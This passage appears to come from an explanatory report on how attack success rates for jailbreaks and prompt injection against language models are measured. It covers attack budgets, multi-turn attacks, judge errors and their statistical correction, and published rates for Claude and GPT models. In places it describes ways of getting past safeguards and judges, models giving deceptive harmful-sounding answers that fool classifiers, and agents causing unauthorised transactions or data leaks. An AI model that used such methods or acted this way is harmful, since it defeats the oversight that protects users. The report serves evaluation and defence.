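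The published compute figures also seem too low. The judge has eight billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per response, so by the paper's own formula a single call would take about 32 trillion operations, more than the paper lists for the entire template attack on either model. The ranking of the attacks by compute is plausible, but the exact ratios may be unreliable.

The curves are most useful when they cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Under the attack that uses a second model, the ordinary version was more robust at low levels of computation and the safety-trained one at higher levels. After ten queries, the ASR was 98% for the ordinary version and 75% for the safety-trained one. Under the attack that uses the target's weights, the ordinary version had the lower ASR, at 36% compared with 67%. A single rate could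 have made either model look safer, depending on the budget and the attack.

The experiments covered only open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, and none of the attacks adapted to a defence. They also stopped at ten queries, so they can't show whether a curve that levels off would rise again after a hundred.

### Money and expert time

Computation matters to an attacker mainly because it costs money, and how much it costs depends on hardware and prices. Deployers can more easily use the dollar costs that Timm and colleagues estimated for finding a universal jailbreak. If a refund is worth $40 and each successful attack costs $60, most thieves will choose another target. Cunningham and colleagues' count of vulnerabilities per thousand queries also measures effort, although it weights all queries equally.

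Working time is the natural measure of effort when people carry out the attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has examined more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards they tested, so recording only success or failure would give all of those systems the same result.

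The institute compared two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to break the first by finding and applying a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took over seven hours and required a new attack. Both attacks then worked about equally well, but the second took roughly 40 times as much effort to find.

The ratio comes from one test of each model, and another expert might have been much faster or slower. It also depends on what is already public. Ten minutes were enough for the first model only because other people had already found its weakness.

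Protection also varies with the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies (2025), from the same institute, gave attack times of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers have concentrated their strongest safeguards on biological weapons, so a deployer who cares about fraud shouldn't rely on the five-hour figure.

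### Conversations

A real attacker can also answer a refusal and continue the conversation. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. They used 2,006 single messages per model and a total of 6,986 attacks in conversations. Seven of the results were:

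| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same attack success rate on single messages, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had one of the higher single-message rates but the lowest conversation rate of the 15 models.

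Amazon's three Nova models had lower attack success rates in conversations than on single messages, which also shows that the two columns measure different things. If the attacker had pursued the same goals with the same opening messages, further turns could only have added successes. But Conley and Chang used one set of prompts for the single messages and another set of attacks for the conversations, so GPT-5.4's ninefold increase reflects the change of test set as well as the extra turns.

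They also divide successes by the number of prompts or attacks, so neither column gives ASR as a share of base requests. The attacks on each model came from only about 97 conversations, so many of them were probably related, and an uncertainty estimate based on the number of attacks is too small.

Conley and Chang ran the same tests on both Grok configurations, so the comparison between them is more reliable. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the attack success rate in conversations. All these figures are for models without the filters and system prompts of finished products, and most of the developers have since released newer models.

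Conley and Chang's earlier study, from November 2025, found that open-weight models were between two and ten times as vulnerable to attacks over several turns as to single-message attacks, according to CFO Dive. Conversations may well be more dangerous, but the higher rate alone doesn't show why, because an attacker can use each turn to build on what the model has already said or simply to try again. Ten independent attempts, each with GPT-5.4's 2.74% chance of success, would succeed at least once on 24.3% of requests, which is almost the same as its rate in conversations.

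*MT-JailBench* (2026) gives direct evidence that the number of tries affects how often attacks succeed. It ran several multi-turn attacks with their original settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions, and again with a smaller budget. Three of the attacks succeeded much less often with the smaller budget, because they rely on backing up or starting again after a refusal. A tester could isolate the effect of conversation by comparing one ten-turn conversation with ten separate messages about the same goal.

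### What a fixed test can still show

All these rates depend on the attacker's methods as well as the number of attempts. A static test set contains attacks written before the defence was tested, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attackers exceeded a 90% success rate against most of 12 published defences, the majority of which had originally been reported to have rates near zero.

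A low rate on a static test is therefore weak evidence of security. The test can still give strong evidence of a problem when the rate is high, because an adaptive attacker can use the same attacks. If 30% of a fixed set of attacks get past the shop's classifier, the shop can conclude that the classifier is inadequate without expert testing.

Static tests are also good for detecting changes. The shop can run the same 200 attacks after every update and use McNemar's test to check whether the system has become worse. An adaptive test is harder to repeat, because a different expert, or the same expert on another day, may find different attacks.

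Many attackers don't adapt much. They copy a jailbreak from a website and give up if it fails. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, so a test with public attacks can identify systems that offer no protection even against these attackers.

Fixed tests are better suited to measuring false refusals than attack success. Honest customers don't redesign their questions to trigger the classifier, so a fixed sample of recent, legitimate messages gives a fair estimate of how many such messages the system will block. A developer can reasonably report a false refusal rate from a fixed sample alongside an attack success rate from an adaptive test.

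### Unlimited or realistic budgets

Evaluators who agree on testing against adaptive attackers still disagree about how much effort those attackers should be allowed. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a lot of computation, because they want to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They follow a tradition in computer security of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. Otherwise, a defence might look strong only because its testers were weak.

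They accept that some systems, such as modern encryption, are secure because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can provide. But they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness matters in practice only if an attacker gains more from exploiting it than the attack costs, so a defender should try to make attacks too expensive rather than impossible. They take this approach from security engineers, who rate a safe or a cipher by the work needed to break it.

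The case for testing with realistic attacker budgets has become stronger as testers have broken more systems. If every system fails against an unlimited attacker, testing against one can't help a deployer choose between a system that fails in ten minutes and one that lasts seven hours. Delay can also be valuable in itself. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can postpone when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare.

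However, the effort measured in a test is only an upper bound on what the next attacker will need. If testers took seven hours to break a defence, somebody with a better method might take one. A developer who chooses the effort limit can also stop the test just before the defence breaks. Both problems are smaller if independent testers set the limit in advance, use attacks adapted to the defence, and publish the success rate at each level of effort.

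The attack budget in a test should depend on the harm. For a request about a chemical weapon, a single success could be catastrophic and a government might pay for it, so the tester should assume a very well-funded attacker. For the shop's $40 refund, a much smaller budget is realistic, but the shop has to consider everything the attacker could gain. If a jailbreak costs $5,000 to find and then works on 1,000 orders, the attacker has paid $5 for each $40 refund.

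## How the judge changes the rate

The shop's policy probably also covers what the model writes, for example by banning fake customer reviews. Writing one leaves no entry in a payment log, as a refund would, so a judge has to decide whether each response counts as a successful attack.

### What judges ask

Suppose a customer asks for a fake review to damage a rival shop, and the assistant writes an obvious joke about a haunted toaster. Whether the attack succeeded depends on the question the judge has to answer:

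| Question | Typical judge | Does the joke count as a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response contain a refusal phrase? | Word list | Yes, because it has no such phrase |
| Is the text unsafe? | Safety classifier | Only if one of its categories covers the joke |
| Did the model do what the user asked? | HarmBench's classifier | Probably not, because a joke isn't a clear example of a fake review |
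| Could the response cause harm? | Person, or language model with written criteria | No |

A word list is the crudest judge and takes the least compute. Wan and colleagues tested a list of 37 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "unethical", that counts any response containing none of them as a successful attack. In one of their examples, a model agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions but then gave a recipe for a sauce, which a word list can easily count as a success. The list also includes everyday words such as "never", so it can misclassify a harmful answer as a refusal.

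A safety classifier compares the text with its own categories of harm. Llama Guard, which deployers also use as a defence, takes both the request and the response as input. OpenAI's Moderation service scores the response alone, so it can flag a refusal that mentions bombs.

Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, Llama 2 13B, to judge whether a response to a HarmBench request is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. This criterion rules out the sauce recipe, but a response can do exactly what a user asked and still be harmless.

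Only the question about harm directly addresses what the shop cares about. It is also the hardest to answer, because a judge may not know whether a chemical procedure would work or whether anyone would believe a false claim.

### StrongREJECT and useless answers

A model that doesn't refuse may still give the attacker nothing useful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

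They therefore designed a judge that scores how useful a response is. A language model reads the forbidden request and the response, reasons about them, and gives three ratings. One records whether the model refused (1) or not (0). The others rate how specific and how convincing the response is on five-point scales, which the software converts to values between 0 and 1. The final score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

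Suppose a response isn't a refusal and is rated four out of five for being specific and two out of five for being convincing. These ratings convert to 0.75 and 0.25, which average to a score of 0.5. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

To test the judge, five people rated 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, and the researchers compared the median ratings with the scores of nine automated judges. Five of them were:

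| Judge | Average score minus human score | Average size of error | Agreement on the ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with an earlier prompt | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI Moderation | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The last column is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the judge and the people rank the jailbreaks in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders. The word list overstated success by almost half the scale and tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher. StrongREJECT did best and HarmBench's classifier came close, but StrongREJECT's own developers ran the test.

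Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks also make models less capable. An ordinary model can answer poorly because it is either unwilling or unable to do better, so they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that rarely refuses. The jailbreaks that most often got past other models' refusals tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's score on 171 harmless exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusals will miss this loss, which helps explain why so many published rates were too high.

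### Whether jailbroken answers are still worse

The loss of capability has become much smaller in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology questions from five benchmarks and measured the share of its normal accuracy that each Claude model lost:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{accuracy without a jailbreak} - \text{accuracy with it}}{\text{accuracy without a jailbreak}}$$

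For each jailbreak and benchmark, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The benchmark performance of Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model in the test, fell by an average of 33.1%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 7.7% when it could reason for as long as possible. Weaker models often failed because they couldn't decipher the question after the jailbreak altered it.

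The best attack matters more than the average, since an attacker can choose which one to use. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. On a separate set of 25 harmful prompts, it got past Anthropic's deployed classifier in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues had found much larger losses on Claude Opus 4 but expected other attacks to preserve more of its ability, and this result supports that expectation.

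Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark requiring the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one requiring the least. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% of its performance under some of the jailbreaks. The study also covers only one family of models, and current classifiers block most of the 28 jailbreaks.

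Testers also can't use harmless questions to find out whether a model holds back on harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites research by Panfilov and colleagues in which models gave deceptive answers that sounded harmful and fooled safety classifiers. A model might answer a jailbroken exam question perfectly and still give a false answer about a weapon. Testers can't assume that jailbroken answers are useful or useless, so they need a judge that checks each one.

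### Eight judges on the same responses

Researchers often leave the definition of success to whoever built their judge. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report an attack success rate, but only five develop their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopt a definition from earlier work, 18 rely on whatever the judge model treats as harmful, and 23 give no definition. Classifiers are the most common judges, in 39 papers, followed by language models in 35, word lists in 14 and people in 13. Some papers use more than one kind of judge.

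To find out how much the choice matters, Wan and colleagues held the responses fixed and changed only the judge. They ran two attacks, one through the prompt and one through the model's activations, on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. With AdvBench's 520 requests, this produced 2,080 responses. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 responses to the prompt attack and counted 48 successes and 992 failures. The team then ran eight judges, including GPT-4o with four prompts taken from published papers:

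| Judge | Rate, Llama 2 | Rate, Llama 3 | Kappa | Successes missed, of 48 | Failures flagged, of 992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Word list | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
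| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the share of responses on which they agree, and *p_e* is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own number of successes but assigned them at random. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human labels on 960 of the 1,040 responses, or 92.3%. Because almost all responses are failures, chance alone would give 90.3% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.21. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the labels on 95.4% of responses but have a kappa of zero. Percentage agreement is therefore almost meaningless when successes are rare.

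Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite orders. Attacks succeeded more than twice as often on Llama 2 as on Llama 3 according to HarmBench's classifier, but more than twice as often on Llama 3 as on Llama 2 according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels show little difference between the two models. Only the Moderation result, which was wrong according to the human labels, was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

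HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 labelled successes on Llama 3, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human labels count as failures. The word list identified 32 of these as refusals, and most of them were responses to requests about bombs or weapons.

The rate also depends on the cutoff, the lowest score that counts as a success. With one prompt, GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3% on the same judgments. With another prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff tried, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 10. A tester who uses a scale should therefore fix the cutoff before seeing the results and publish the rate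 at other cutoffs too.

According to all eight judges, the attack on the activations succeeded far more often than the attack through the prompt. The measured gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the judge.

The human labels come from a single annotator, one of the paper's authors, so they are a reference point rather than ground truth. She wrote her criteria after a trial run and fixed them before labelling the 1,040 responses. For severe requests, such as weapons, a response counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the response had to be capable of causing harm. Another careful annotator might draw these lines elsewhere, and some of the "missed" successes would then become correct rejections. Wan and colleagues also note that an annotator can't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.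 The judges' true positive rates are uncertain because there were only 48 successes. HarmBench's classifier caught 27 of them, or 56%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 69%.

### How errors distort the rate

If a judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are known, its effect on the attack success rate follows from a short formula:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \text{true rate} + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

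The first term counts the real successes that the judge catches, and the second counts the failures that it flags by mistake. Suppose the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 3%, and a defence cuts the true rate from 20% to 1%:

| | True rate | Real successes caught | Failures flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 20% | 18.0% | 2.4% | 20.4% |
| With the defence | 1% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 3.9% |

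The defence cut the true attack success rate by a factor of 20, but the measured rate fell only by a factor of about five. More than three quarters of the measured 3.9% comes from the judge's mistakes. Even a perfect defence would have a measured rate of 3%.

The same judge can also understate the attack success rate. Its two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is 23%. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above.

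Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

$$\text{true rate} \approx \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the defended system, the corrected rate is (3.87 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. Testers estimate the TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have labelled.

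*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the correction fails if the judge's TPR and FPR are equal, because such a judge flags successes and failures equally often and its verdicts carry no information. The correction is also unreliable when the two rates are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction's variance grows with 1/(TPR − FPR)², and warns against using it indiscriminately. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, the correction turns a two-point error in the measured rate into a 2.3-point error. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, it turns the same error into a 20-point error.

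A good judge can cause trouble too when the true rate is low. For a true rate *θ*, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{measured}) + (1-\theta)^2\operatorname{Var}(\text{FPR}) + \theta^2\operatorname{Var}(\text{TPR})}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

At a true rate of 1%, an error in the estimated FPR therefore shifts the result 99 times as much as an equal error in the TPR. Suppose the tester estimated the 3% FPR from 100 labelled failed attacks, and the judge flagged three of them. The 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 1% to 8.5%. If the FPR is really 1%, the defended system's true rate is 3.2%. If it is 4%, the formula gives a negative rate. A tester who wants to show that a strong defence works should label many more failed attacks than successful ones.

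The formula also describes one decision per base request, so for a best-of-K rate, its FPR must apply to the K attempts as a group.

### Equal accuracy is not enough

Testers often assume that a comparison is fair if they use the same judge for both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed on exactly half of the requests for two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. One system still has a measured rate of 46% and the other 60%. The following error rates produce those figures:

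| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge's mistakes are mostly missed successes for system A and mostly false alarms for system B. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake the same way, but missed successes lower the measured rate and false alarms raise it.

A judge's error rate can differ between target models. In Wan and colleagues' data, HarmBench's classifier detected 17 of the 22 labelled successes on Llama 2 (77%), but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3 (38%). Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often misclassified a characteristic safe response of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that error with other models. In the same study, the attack success rates under a rule-based judge were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude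 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge based on ChatGPT, they were 64% and 36%, which reverses the order.

A defence can also change the judge's error rates. If the shop's classifier replaces blocked replies with one fixed message, the judge will label them all the same way. It might never raise a false alarm on that message, or it might always raise one if the message mentions the forbidden subject. The tester should check how the judge labels the message before comparing the two versions.

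### Judges under changed style or attack

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of ordinary responses. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether four judges would reach the same decisions after a model had rewritten the responses in another style. They used 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, and human annotators confirmed that the rewriting had almost never changed whether a response was harmful. Rewriting them as stories had the largest effect:

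| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | As stories | Harmless responses flagged, original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With HarmBench's classifier, the measured success rate falls from 55% to 39%, although the true rate is 50% both times. If the shop switched to a model that wrote more like a novelist, it could see a similar drop without becoming any safer. Each response counts for two percentage points here, so small differences in the table mean little.

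Eiras and colleagues also altered the responses to mislead the judges, but left the harmful content in place. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, then missed all 50 harmful ones. The researchers made these changes directly, so the test doesn't show how easily an attacker could get a model to produce such responses.

A judge's false positive rate depends on what the responses to failed attacks look like. HarmBench's classifier flagged 22% of harmless responses as harmful in Eiras and colleagues' test but only 0.6% in Wan and colleagues'. In Wan and colleagues' test, 97% of the harmless responses contained a refusal phrase from the word list, and most judges recognise a plain refusal. Testers therefore can't use the error rates from a judge's original publication in the correction formula.

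*A Coin Flip for Safety* has the most pessimistic results. Its researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models, which they had attacked in five ways, including with plain requests. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges did little better than chance. On responses to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right in 45% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the largest Gemma model. Changing the threshold of JailJudge, another judge, didn't help. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability that it scored a harmful response above a harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

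These figures don't measure how well judges do on ordinary responses, because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge, a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This left out nearly all the plain refusals and kept the cases most likely to confuse a judge. But the figures still matter for attack success rates, because the flagged responses are the ones counted as successes.

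The paper reports 1,437 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives their shares as 78% and 22%. If the counts are right, the percentages are swapped, and only 22% of the responses the first judge flagged were harmful. The labelling was not especially strict, since partial compliance counted as harmful, and so did instructions that wouldn't work.

Judge errors distorted the measured success rate most for an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that looks most harmful, which gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, this attack had the highest measured success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. This adjustment removes false alarms but leaves out the successes the judge missed. The result is the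 true rate times the judge's true positive rate (TPR), which is somewhat too low.

Using several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tended to fail on the same responses, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting results under more than one judge. This is a good way to find out that a conclusion depends on the judge, but agreement between judges is much weaker evidence that the conclusion is right.

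### Validating a judge

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers measure and report a judge's performance separately for each system and each attack. To do so, a tester first writes down what counts as a success, including whether an answer has to be useful, and picks a judge that applies the same criteria. People then label a random sample of responses from every combination of system and attack, without knowing which system produced a response or the judge's verdict on it. At least two people should label each response independently, so that the tester can calculate kappa between them. If two careful people often disagree, the criteria need more work before anyone concludes that the judge is inaccurate.

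Human labelling is affordable for ordinary subjects. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 for five people to label 1,361 responses, or less than $2 per response. Labels for responses about chemical or biological weapons would cost far more, because few people can tell whether the instructions in them are correct.

The sample has to include responses that the judge didn't flag, or the tester can't estimate how many successes the judge missed. Suppose the shop tries ten attacks on each of its 200 requests, and the judge flags 60 of the 2,000 responses. People read all 60 and find 15 real successes. They also read a random 300 of the other 1,940 and find none. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the unflagged responses could still be successes, which is about 19. The true number is probably between 15 and 34, compared with the 60 that the judge flagged. To get an attack success rate, the shop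 then counts how many of the 200 requests had at least one success.

When a test is too large for this, the tester can use the correction formula and calculate how uncertain the corrected rate is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, shows how. GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers were similar, with a TPR of 87.1% and an FPR of 3.2% on 164 labelled pairs. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the TPR and FPR from the range that the labels allowed. They took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They drew whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related. A tester of attacks should draw whole base requests for the same reason.

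That study assumes the judge's error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs. The equivalent assumption in a security test is that the judge does equally well on every system and attack, but evidence from Wan and colleagues and *A Coin Flip for Safety* contradicts it. Labels from the undefended shop therefore can't replace labels from the defended one. The defended shop may produce too few successes to estimate a TPR, in which case a person should read every response the judge flags.

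## What developers and outside testers publish

Developers publish most of their attack success rates in system cards, the reports they release with new models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that developers usually describe safeguards in their own terms and compare a model with its predecessor. Readers can see whether the model has improved, but not how it compares with a competitor's.

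### Rates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

Both companies have published detailed figures, especially for prompt injection. OpenAI's come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A post by Anthropic gives browser results for Claude Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives them for Claude Opus 4.8. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Claude Opus 5's results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds its browser result. The table also includes FAR.AI's test of four models. A dash marks a condition that does not accompany the figure:

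| Model and test | Attacks | Attempts per result | Judge | Safeguards | Baseline | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Adaptive, 100 tries per environment | 1 | — | Off, then on | Same model | 8.0%, then 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 129 environments | 1 | — | Off, then on | Same model | 31.5%, then 0.5% |
| Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | — | — | — | — | 0% |
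| Opus 5, Gray Swan | — | 15 | — | — | Opus 4.8 | 2.0%, from 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan | 1,810 fixed attacks | 15 | — | On | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5%, from 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's injections | Automated attacker | 1 | — | — | Earlier model | 0.21%, from 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's fixed jailbreaks | Prompts aimed at older GPT models | 1 | — | Off | Older GPT models | Lower than baseline |
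| Four models, FAR.AI | 1,500 attacks, 360 goals | 1 | GPT-5.4-mini, three ratings | On | Plain request, ten tries | 0 to 63 universal jailbreaks by random search |

None of the developers names the judge that decided whether the attacks in its figures succeeded. This matters more for jailbreaks than for prompt injection, where a program can often check what the agent did.

The Gray Swan results for Astra (8.5%) and Opus 5 (2.0%) are not directly comparable, although both give the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both tests, with a rate of 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the tests must differ in some way, perhaps in the attacks or the model's settings.

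GPT-5.6 Sol's results allow a rough comparison between OpenAI's test and Anthropic's. Astra's rate was 31% of Sol's in OpenAI's test. If that proportion held in Anthropic's, Astra would score about 6%, which is higher than Opus 5 but well below the 16.5% that Schneier quotes for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model there from outside Anthropic. This is a guess, since the proportion may not hold.

OpenAI says that Astra ran with its safeguards enabled, but doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol did. If Sol ran without them, the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% came partly from the safeguards and partly from the new model. The attacks came from competitions in early 2026, months before Astra's release, so this was a static test for Astra.

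Comparing tests from different dates can be misleading, even when they come from the same company. In the browser tests without safeguards, attempts succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 31.5% against the newer Opus 4.8. But VentureBeat reports that within the later test, success rates fell with each model generation, from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the higher rate for Opus 4.8 was probably due to stronger attacks.

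The results with safeguards off and on are the most useful for judging runtime enforcement. On Opus 4.5, Anthropic's improved safeguards cut the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%, while its original safeguards cut it only to 7.6%. With about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each figure, a difference of 0.4 points is well within the margin of error, so this test gives no good evidence that the original safeguards protected that model.

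Those rates are shares of attempts. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment, so a rate of 1.4% is compatible with at least one success in most environments. Opus 5's zero is a share of scenarios, and with 129 scenarios the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3%. Opus 4.8 also had no successful attacks against it in the 129 scenarios with safeguards on and reasoning off, so the zero alone doesn't show that Opus 5 is better.

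Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% after eight attempts, so the model must have been much weaker in some scenarios than in others.

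The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older Gray Swan figures, with attack success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for one, ten and 100 attempts. These come from an earlier benchmark, so comparing them with Opus 5's 2.0% doesn't show how much progress was made in a year.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's jailbreak tests run on the model without its production classifiers, so they measure the resistance that comes from training. Outsiders can't use them to judge OpenAI's runtime enforcement.

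The fixed jailbreak test also favours the new model. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to defeat its earlier models, and it acknowledges that those models do worse on the test for that reason. Suppose two models are equally robust and each fails on its own random 10% of attacks. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the older model, the older one will fail on all of them and the newer one on about 10%, so the newer one will look ten times as safe. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker that it had not used in training, which guards against leakage but doesn't remove the selection effect.

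In another, better-designed OpenAI test, attackers that adapt over several turns get *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. OpenAI plots the results against *n* and reports that Astra does better than earlier models, even though these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training.

OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra against prompt injection and to test it. GPT-Red's success rate per attempt fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, its success rate over 15 attempts would have fallen from 44% to 3%, a factor of 14. On Gray Swan's attacks, the rate over 15 attempts fell by a factor of only three. The attacks differ in other ways too, but one would expect a smaller gain on outside attacks if Astra had partly learned patterns specific to GPT-Red.

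OpenAI also tested a rule written in the prompt. Its confirmation policy tells an agent when to get the user's approval, for example before some purchases. The test placed agents in workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and counted tasks that ended in an unauthorised transaction, a data leak or similar harm:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
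| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

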